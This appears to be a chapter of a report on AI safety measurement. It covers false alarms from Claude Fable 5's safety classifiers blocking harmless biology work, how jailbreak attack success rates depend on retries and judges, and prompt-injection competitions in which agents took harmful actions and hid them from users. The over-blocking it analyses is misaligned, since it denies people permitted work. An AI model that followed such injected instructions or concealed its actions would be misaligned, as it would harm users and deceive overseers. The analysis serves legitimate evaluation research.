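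Companies use human feedback to train their models, so it matters whether users prefer disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model, which is trained on human choices to score responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw disempowering replies, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more responses did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. The preference model therefore did not show the clear preference found in the thumbs-up data, at least on prompts that the researchers had selected to be difficult.

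## False alarms from Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers

OpenAI and Anthropic used the classifiers in the previous section to count past conversations. Other classifiers screen requests as they arrive, so a false alarm changes the answer a user gets. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with such classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's outputs).

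In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Anthropic calls this a fallback. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the API that developers use to connect their own software to it blocks flagged requests by default, and developers have to opt in if they want Opus to answer instead. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains, so text that users did not write can trigger a fallback.

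### The average session and the biologist's session

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, it wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". Both statements can be true if few sessions involve biology.

| Sessions | Number | With a fallback | Rate |
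|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3,000 | 2,850 | 95% |
| Everything else | 97,000 | 970 | 1% |
| All | 100,000 | 3,820 | 3.8% |

Over a month of 20 sessions, a biologist would hit a fallback in about 19, while someone who never asks about biology would have roughly an 18% chance of seeing one at all. The 3.8% average predicts neither person's experience well. Anthropic's two statements also limit how common biology could have been. If 95% of biology sessions had a fallback, biology made up at most 5.3% of all sessions, even if nothing else ever triggered the classifiers.

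The 5% fallback rate includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so it is not a false positive rate. It also doesn't measure the share of work that Opus did, because after a fallback the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. One fallback can therefore lead to dozens of Opus replies.

Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* argues that the 5% figure "misses the point" because the affected sessions may belong to the customers who matter most, such as AI labs, chip designers and security researchers. Anthropic briefly published an estimate that the safeguards against frontier AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The estimate appeared in the first version of the system card, which Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you,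 you'll never know*.

If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organizations, and those organizations each sent an average number of requests, the safeguards would have affected 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more requests than the average customer, which would lower the rate. If those organizations produced 3% of all traffic, the rate would be 1%.

Those estimates described safeguards that would have made Fable's answers worse without telling the user. Researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic replaced the hidden measures with an ordinary, visible fallback. The revised system card omits the concentration figure and says instead that the new safeguards should not affect "the vast majority of AI development or research". The first version had said this of coding work. The new assurance is stronger because AI development is a much smaller category than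 coding and much closer to what the classifiers are meant to detect.

### A test on 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test, measures false-positive rates by subject. The testers took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. They sent each question to Fable 5 separately through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked for only the letter of the answer. They repeated the test with Opus 4.8 as a control.

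| Subject | Why the testers chose it | Blocked by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school math, philosophy, econometrics | No plausible danger | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | Ordinary coursework near a restricted subject | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| College chemistry | Same | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| College medicine | Same | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Virology | Subject the classifiers target | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Computer security | Same | 0 of 15 |
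| All | | 43 of 120 (36%) |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks came from Fable's additional safeguards rather than the wording of the prompt or the test software. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long muscles take to replenish an energy store after hard exercise.

The overall block rate of 36% depends on the testers' mix of subjects. Fable blocked 72% of the questions in biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, which made up half the test, and none of the rest. A student who asked only a tenth of their questions in those four subjects would have about 7% of all their questions blocked.

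Fable blocked only four more school biology questions than virology questions, though the testers emphasize the difference. If the classifier treated the two subjects alike, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Even 15 blocks out of 15 are compatible with a true block rate as low as 78%, and that calculation treats the first 15 questions as a random sample. Fable was still clearly blocking a lot of harmless coursework.

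The zero block rate for computer security is harder to generalize. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The exam questions ask about concepts, and the classifier may react mainly to practical work such as writing attack code. The block rate for "cybersecurity questions" can therefore be near 0% or near 100%, depending on which questions are sampled.

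The test contained no dangerous requests, so it cannot show how many the classifier would miss. The testers also warn that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model. A blocked giraffe question may not have been the classifier's mistake, because Anthropic had decided to block nearly all biology, and a classifier that followed that rule perfectly would still have blocked it. Better training would not have fixed such false alarms unless Anthropic also changed the rule.

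### The August update

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, to include more detailed exemptions for harmless uses. It then retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Requests that still triggered a fallback now went to the newer Opus 5.

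Anthropic expected total fallbacks to fall by much less on some products than on others. From these forecasts we can estimate how large a share of each product's fallbacks biology had caused. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product and other fallbacks did not change, then:

fall in all fallbacks = 0.85 × biology's earlier share

On Claude.ai, the chatbot's website, the expected fall was 67%, and 67 / 85 gives an earlier share of 79%.

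| Product | Expected fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before | Biology's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Claude Cowork (office tasks) | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% | 1% |

So a chatbot user could expect two-thirds of all fallbacks to disappear, while a programmer on Claude Code could expect about a sixth to disappear, far fewer than the 85% figure alone would suggest.

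The 85% is an average over products, so the shares are approximate, but the contrast between products is fairly certain. Biology fallbacks cannot fall by more than 100%, so biology must have caused at least 67% of the fallbacks on Claude.ai. Biology could have caused as large a share on the developer platform only if biology fallbacks there fell by just 10% or so.

A later statement makes the 85% figure less certain. The August figure covered all biology-related fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, said that the new safeguards trigger 85% less often for "benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". If this narrower description is right, biology fallbacks as a whole fell by less than 85%, because professional requests stayed blocked. Biology's earlier shares of fallbacks would then be higher than the table gives.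 On Claude.ai, biology fallbacks must have fallen by at least 67%, because a smaller fall would mean that biology had caused more than 100% of the earlier fallbacks.

Under the August description, roughly 85% of the launch blocks were false alarms by Anthropic's later standard, because they stopped requests that the company was willing to let Fable answer two months later. The share would be lower if the new classifier also lets through requests that it should stop.

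Fallbacks could drop this much even if the new classifier missed more dangerous requests. As a hypothetical example, suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 20 of them for dangerous requests, and the new one causes 150. The reduction is 85% whether those 150 include all 20 dangerous requests or only 10. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, where dual-use means that the same knowledge could help make a cure or a weapon. The announcement does not give a miss rate for either classifier.

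The average also includes users who saw little change. Fable still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said in August that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A medical student could have seen nearly all their fallbacks disappear while a virologist saw almost no difference.

The September release made a similar change to the cybersecurity safeguards, but Anthropic treats two different measures as one in its announcement. It first says that the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and later that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, which would include correct interventions. Anthropic says part of the reduction comes from its decision to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. Blocking such a search was correct under the old rules but would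 now be a false alarm, so the figure combines the effects of a more accurate classifier and a more permissive policy.

The choice of reference population also matters for billing. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything, including those blocked by the biology classifier, but not for those blocked by the cybersecurity classifier. On its help page, Anthropic says it charges for the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but it doesn't give the rates there. Even if the biology classifier blocks a small share of all harmless requests, the share could be many times higher among harmless biology requests, so a biology teacher could still be charged often for blocked questions.

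### The case for a broad filter, and against it

Anthropic defends the launch settings by comparing the harm from false alarms with the harm from misses. A false alarm sends a user to a model that is still very capable, while a miss could help someone build a biological weapon. If a miss is a million times as harmful as a false alarm, it makes sense to block any kind of request when more than about one in a million requests of that kind are dangerous.

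Anthropic has some evidence that the danger is real. In one exercise described in the system card, six teams used Mythos 5, the same model without some of Fable's safeguards, to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams led by general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

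The argument that a false alarm does less harm than a missed threat is persuasive for requests to redesign a virus, but it hardly applies to a question about giraffes, which has almost no chance of contributing to a weapon and which any textbook could answer. Anthropic blocked school biology mainly because it did not yet have a classifier precise enough to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones, and waiting for one would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Biologists could still use Opus in the meantime, so they lost little, and everyone else got the new model sooner.

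Users replied that the filter also caught work that was not biology research. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable on launch day to plan how to translate a genomics program into another programming language. Fable's safeguards flagged the request immediately, although Opus models had already helped Patro translate other software from the same laboratory. Programming tasks like this one may partly explain why biology caused about a fifth of the fallbacks on Claude Code.

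*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other users had sessions stop partway through a task and that the over-blocking became a running joke. These stories show that false alarms disrupted real work, but they can't show how often, because people who had no trouble had no reason to post about it.

A vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same request, so even a more precise classifier cannot always tell them apart. Anthropic's other approach is to check who is asking. At launch, it promised an access program for biologists. In late August, Anthropic's *expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants, while other researchers in biology and chemistry remained limited to Opus models. From September, the program, called the Life Sciences Verification Program, offered Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional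 research, at first only to some organizations in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current model is available to vetted organizations for life-science work.

The program will make Fable's fallback rate harder to interpret. In the invented example above, if half of the 3,000 biology sessions moved to Mythos, the overall fallback rate would drop from 3.8% to 2.4% with no change to Fable's classifiers. It would drop by the same amount if those biologists had given up on Fable, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that biologists are better served.

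### Blocked questions in benchmark scores

Outside testers had to decide how to score questions that Fable's safeguards blocked. They could count them as failures, use Opus's answers, or leave them out. Vals AI published results for the first two options. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Fable 93.18% with Opus's answers included, which put it in second place. Fable scored 55.56% and came 94th when blocked questions were counted as failures.

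If both scores come from the same run, we can estimate what the third option would have given. The 37.6-point gap consists of questions that Fable's safeguards blocked and Opus then answered correctly, so the safeguards blocked at least 37.6% of the set. They blocked at most 44.4%, because Fable itself answered 55.56% correctly.

| Treatment of blocked questions | GPQA Diamond score | What it describes |
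|---|---|---|
| Answered by Opus | 93.18% | What a user with automatic fallback gets |
| Counted as failures | 55.56% | What a developer gets from the API with no fallback set up |
| Left out | Between 89% and 100% | Fable's accuracy on the questions it was allowed to answer |

All three scores are legitimate for different purposes. The last, like the error rate of a model that abstains, can be compared only with other models' results on the same questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the first two treatments gave nearly the same score, 75.14% with Opus's answers and 74.92% with blocks counted as failures, so a reader could not have seen the collapse on science from that index alone.

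Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers toward Fable's score on about 8% of the tasks in its index, and Fable ranked first. That score describes the product well but understates the difference between the two models, because on those tasks it compares Opus with itself.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long practical tasks, reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks Fable completed alone, 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus, and 22.0% overall. It also reports that the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks, but that share would give an overall rate of 21.0%. An overall rate of 22.0% implies a share of about 15%, so the figures probably rest on different sets of tasks or different weights.

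Anthropic's own comparisons also score flagged tasks in different ways. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. According to a note in Anthropic's announcement, Fable 5 received a zero wherever its safeguards intervened, while Opus completed the affected tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the change in scoring, and how much depends on how many tasks triggered the safeguards.

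The same announcement includes a cleaner comparison, between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. On the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, they scored 60.9% and 55.8%, respectively. The gap of about five points is a rough estimate of how much Fable's stricter safeguards lower its score on those tasks, even with Opus filling in.

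## Comparing attack methods by success rate

A model's safeguards also have to work against people who try to get past them. Researchers test this by red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Many of the attacks are jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually summarize the results as an attack success rate, which they use to claim that one attack method is more effective than another, or that one model is safer than another.

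Attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed, as the name suggests (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison requires valid measurement*). A goal is a harmful request that the attacker wants answered, and it may get one attempt or several hundred. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 requests 50 times and gets a harmful answer to 60 of them, once each. The success rate is 60% of goals but 1.2% of attempts (60 of 5,000).

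### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare red-teaming with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years and 40% of those on the old drug do, these numbers describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know how future patients would do on each drug. Statisticians call the observed number the estimate and the corresponding population quantity the estimand.

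For a jailbreak, the estimand is the probability that an attacker achieves a goal. It depends on which responses truly count as harmful, what population of requests the attacker draws from, and what the attacker is able to do, including how many times they can try. Two success rates support a claim about safety or effectiveness if they meet two conditions:

- Conceptual coherence: the two estimands are worth comparing. A three-year survival rate for one drug and a two-year rate for another fail this condition, however large the trial.
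- Measurement validity: each observed rate accurately measures its estimand.

A confidence interval doesn't test either condition, because it covers only the chance variation in a sample.

### One response against 392

The paper's main example of incoherence comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who tested two attack methods on Meta's open model Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, they collected 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted the attack as successful if a judge found that response harmful. For GCG, they collected one response per request.

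To see how much this matters, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
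| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |

An attack method that works in 1% of attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so it would score higher than a method that works 90% of the time but is tried only once.

Generation Exploitation might still win a fair comparison, but we can't tell from 0.89 and 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, using its intermediate prompts. The original comparison has some merit, since GCG does a lot of computing before its single response, and an attacker may care more about total computation than about the number of responses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, also warn that equal numbers of responses do not mean equal computation, and recommend reporting success at several budgets.

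On the open model Vicuna, one method had a 32% success rate with a single response per request, and another had 64% with up to 25. When both methods had up to five responses, the first reached 66% and the second 16%. This change also gave the second method fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

The formula applies to a single request. Over a set of requests, the result depends on how the chance of success varies between them. In this invented example, Method A has a 5% chance of success on every request, while Method B has a 60% chance on a fifth of the requests and no chance on the rest.

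| Attempts per request | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a real case of this reversal on GPT-4.1 mini, where the method that was behind after one attempt was ahead by the 15th. To avoid running every attempt, they used 100 attempts per request to estimate how the chance of success varies across requests. This let them predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts to within about 2 percentage points on average, while a simpler prediction was off by 12.

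### Repeating the plain request

If retries raise success rates so much, an attack method should have to do better than repeating the original request. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with 160 requests from *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which compares 17 attack methods. They sent each request unmodified to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with the randomness of its output set high. The judge found at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. In the original study, a single unmodified attempt had succeeded on 31% of the requests, the best attack method on 88%, and most of the others on less than 60%.

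So repetition alone came close to the best method, although the comparison is rough. The two studies used different judges. Chu and colleagues also allowed 50 responses per question for only one method. For the others, they took a single response to each candidate prompt, so the plain requests may have had more chances to succeed than some of the attacks.

High randomness can also produce garbled text that a judge mistakes for a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at an ordinary randomness setting, sending 50 plain requests to the same model 100 times each. With one response per request, all three judges put the success rate at zero. With 100 responses, they put it at 100%, 80% and 50%, and one researcher who read the responses informally estimated about 42%. Even the lowest figure is far above zero, so one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

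Trying several versions of an attack raises the same issue. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested one method with nine different settings on 100 requests to the open model Mistral-7B. The attack succeeded on 69% of requests with the best setting and on 39.7% on average across settings, while 88% of requests succeeded with at least one setting. Reporting only the 69% overstates how well the method typically works and understates how many requests are vulnerable.

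The researchers conclude that different settings succeed on different requests. Retries could also explain the 88%. The three strongest runs, one for each version of the attack, succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If every request were equally vulnerable and the runs were independent, at least one of the three would succeed on 93% of requests. Running the best version three times would show how much of the gain comes from variety rather than retries.

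### Requests that are not harmful

An attack's success rate also depends on which requests it is tested on. Chu and colleagues used ten requests in each of 16 categories, all of which are supposed to break the usage policies of major AI companies. But the models they tested answered between 31% and 52% of the requests with no attack, and up to 94% in some categories, so either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless.

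Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. The adult-content category, for example, includes a question about how to use dating apps successfully. They judged that answering the ten requests in the political category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly allowed in two. Many of the requests ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign emails, without giving the details it would need.

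Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 0.80 for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Each of the ten requests can contribute at most 0.10 to that rate. Only one of them clearly breaks the policy, so the other nine must account for at least 0.70.

Two annotators checked every question in the set, and the researchers designed it to cover more subjects than earlier sets, one of which had 24 requests about bombs. They also combined the policies of five companies, so a request that OpenAI allows might break another company's rules. The borderline cases depend on how broadly one reads a ban on "facilitating" political campaigning. However, the claim about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was specifically about OpenAI's policy, and most of the political requests are poor evidence for it.

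Harmless requests in a test set also make attack methods look more alike. Suppose two methods succeed on 10% and 40% of truly harmful requests, and 30% of the test set consists of harmless requests that the model always answers. The measured rates would be 37% and 58%, so the second method would look about 1.6 times as successful as the first instead of four times. The 83% for repeated plain requests has the same weakness because it comes from this set.

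Comparisons between categories are also hard to interpret. A model may fail more often on requests about crime than on requests about hate speech simply because the crime requests are easier to get answered. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real user traffic, since the rates would then describe how often the model complies with the harmful requests people actually send.

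### Errors by the judge

Even with sensible requests and equal numbers of attempts, a judge has to decide which responses are harmful. For one response per request, the measured success rate will on average be:

expected rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The sensitivities and false positive rates below follow from the other numbers in their example.

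| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge more often mistakes its harmless responses for harmful ones. The researchers cite an earlier study that found such a difference between real models. Judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. The researchers recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method so that readers can correct for them.

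Judge errors build up over repeated attempts just as real successes do, so a judge that is accurate enough for one response per request can be useless for several hundred. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a model that never gives a harmful answer would appear to fail on 39% of goals after 50 independent attempts at each, and on 98% after 392.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives evidence that an automated judge's errors can change which attack method ranks highest. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 attack responses that the judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. The paper gives these counts but appears to have swapped the percentages. In one comparison, the method that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged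 responses that were correctly flagged, and the lowest afterward.

That correction may be too harsh. When the judge flags five responses to the same request, the attack has succeeded if at least one of them is truly harmful, and that is more likely than any particular flag being correct. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request for this reason.

The title refers to the finding that four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these responses. But one judge had already labeled every response in the sample harmful, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest to classify. The judges would be considerably more accurate across all the responses a red-team test produces.

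Some benchmarks reduce the effect of judge errors by testing each request both with and without an attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, did this with 264 requests on eight open models. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, then:

measured gap = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true gap

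False alarms then cannot create a gap where none exists, although errors make a real gap look smaller. With the judge from the example above, a measured gap of 7.57 points would mean a true gap of 12.6. The errors will not cancel if an attack produces strange responses that are harder to judge. The gap for individual models also varies widely around the average. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

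### Eight judges, same responses

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) reviews how 76 red-teaming papers decided what was harmful. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the model they used as a judge.

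The researchers then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran GCG on 520 requests against each of two older Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and gave all 1,040 responses to eight automated judges. One of the researchers also labeled every response by hand and counted 48 successes. The table shows results for four of the eight judges.

| Judge | Success rate on Llama 2 | Success rate on Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms |
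|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Human labels show little difference in vulnerability between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but Llama 3 is less than half as vulnerable as Llama 2 according to the HarmBench classifier and more than twice as vulnerable according to OpenAI Moderation. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly ones involving fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 Llama 3 responses, of which 32 appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It evaluates only the response, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

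Only the OpenAI Moderation result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so statistical significance would not have protected a reader from the wrong conclusion. Overall accuracy would not have helped either. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human on 92% of responses, but a judge that called every attack a failure would have agreed on 95%.

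Judges can disagree without being mistaken. OpenAI built its moderation tool to detect several kinds of harmful content, but not misinformation. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, some judges flagged it for violence and others treated it as a joke. The human labels also reflect one person's judgment. The criteria required fake news to be plausible enough to cause harm, but for weapons they counted any steps towards the goal, even if they would not work.

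Scoring rules had a similar effect. When one judge rated the responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

Larger differences were much more stable across judges. A second attack method had a higher success rate than GCG under all eight judges, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The choice of judge therefore matters most when two methods or models have similar success rates, as they often do when a paper claims a modest improvement.

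### Examples instead of rates

Red-teamers can reply that many of them are looking for examples of failures so that developers can fix them, not trying to measure a rate. One example is enough to prove that a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and limit their criticism to work that compares success rates. When the goal is to find examples, it is reasonable to make hundreds of attempts and use an oversensitive judge, as long as a person checks the results.

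Whether one failure is evidence that a model is dangerous depends on how many attempts it took. Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, gives an example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and a tester tries 520. No failures would favor the lower rate by about 14 to 1. One failure would still favor it by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times.

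The result changes for rarer harms. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a test with no failures favors the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, while a test with one failure favors the higher rate by 1.5 to 1. The single failure is stronger evidence, though still weak. Readers can't do either calculation for an example published without the number of attempts.

Kaur also shows that the attack with the highest success rate is not necessarily the best for distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds provides no evidence about whether a given model is safe. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine.

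## Prompt injection rates by attempt, scenario and product

In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions that make an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser) act against the rules or wishes of the people it works for. The attacker may type them into the chat (a direct attack) or hide them in an email, web page or file that the agent reads during a task (an indirect attack).

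In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a clerk with access to medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, a rate of 3.4%. Participants still made every model break its rules on every target behavior, so the success rate is 100% when measured by behavior instead of by attempt.

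### What the 12.7% divides by

Zou and colleagues also publish a table of average success rates, and its overall figure is neither 3.4% nor 100%.

| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breaches | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Conflicting objectives | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
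| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

The 5.7% rate covers only direct attacks, and the 27.1% rate covers only indirect attacks. Combining them gives 12.7% if about a third of the cases are indirect. But 3.4% is lower than both the direct and indirect rates, so it can't be a weighted average of them, and the table must be based on something other than pooled individual attempts.

Zou and colleagues define their main success rate as successes divided by user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts. If the table uses sessions too, 62,000 successes at 12.7% imply about 490,000 sessions, with an average of 3.7 attempts in each. They do not state what the table averages over, so this is an inference. Weighting every model or scenario equally, regardless of its number of attempts, could also produce a figure different from 3.4%.

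The mix of attacks also affects the ranking of the violations. Conflicting objectives, where the agent adopts a harmful goal that overrides its safety rules, has the lowest rate in the last column, but it is the only row with no indirect attacks. On direct attacks alone, it has the second-highest rate, and prohibited actions falls from second place to last.

### Chats, submissions and duplicates

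A follow-up competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), may help explain the 12.7%. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models, using only indirect attacks. They could try an attack in a chat and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging.

| Denominator | Calculation | Success rate |
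|---|---|---|
| All chats | 8,648 / 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Judged submissions | 8,648 / 67,634 | 12.8% |

These two rates are very close to the 3.4% and 12.7% of the year before, so the 2025 table may also have counted judged submissions. Dziemian and colleagues base their headline rates on chats, which is better for measuring how often an attack works because people mostly submit attacks that seem to have worked. However, this method counts every unsubmitted chat as a failure, including any that would have passed.

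Both counts exclude duplicates, because the organizers removed attacks with exactly the same text as another attack on the same model and scenario. Suppose a participant finds one attack that works and sends it 50 times, while 950 different attacks fail. The raw success rate is 5%, but after removing copies it is 1 in 951, or 0.1%. Without this rule, a participant could raise a model's measured vulnerability by resending one successful attack. However, removing duplicates also discards information about how reliably an attack works, which matters to an attacker who can retry.

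Removing exact copies doesn't make the remaining attacks independent, because a copy with one changed character still counts as a new attack. Among the 2,679 successful attacks that the organizers chose for a benchmark, one participant submitted 63 near copies of the same template. The 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity. Despite their number, the 271,588 chats therefore resemble a study of a few dozen skilled attackers.

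In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall success rate, 8.5%, but it took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining criteria in about half of those. The 16% figure is the relevant one for someone worried about deleted files, whether or not the agent admits deleting them.

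Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate, and 17 times as often against Gemini. They broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted toward the results and Opus in 13, so Gemini was less than three times as vulnerable per scenario.

### Resistant and vulnerable goals

The formula for repeated attempts in the previous section works for a whole set of goals only if they are all equally vulnerable. We can test that assumption on Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred.

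| Attempts | Measured | If every goal falls 4.7% of the time | If 63% of goals fall 7.5% of the time and the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The assumption that all goals are equally vulnerable is nearly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for a hundred. The invented two-group model in the last column closely fits all three measurements. In this model, attackers achieve the easy goals early, so most later attempts go to the hard ones. The 63% average therefore describes hardly any individual goal, because a persistent attacker almost always succeeds on the vulnerable goals and almost never on the others.

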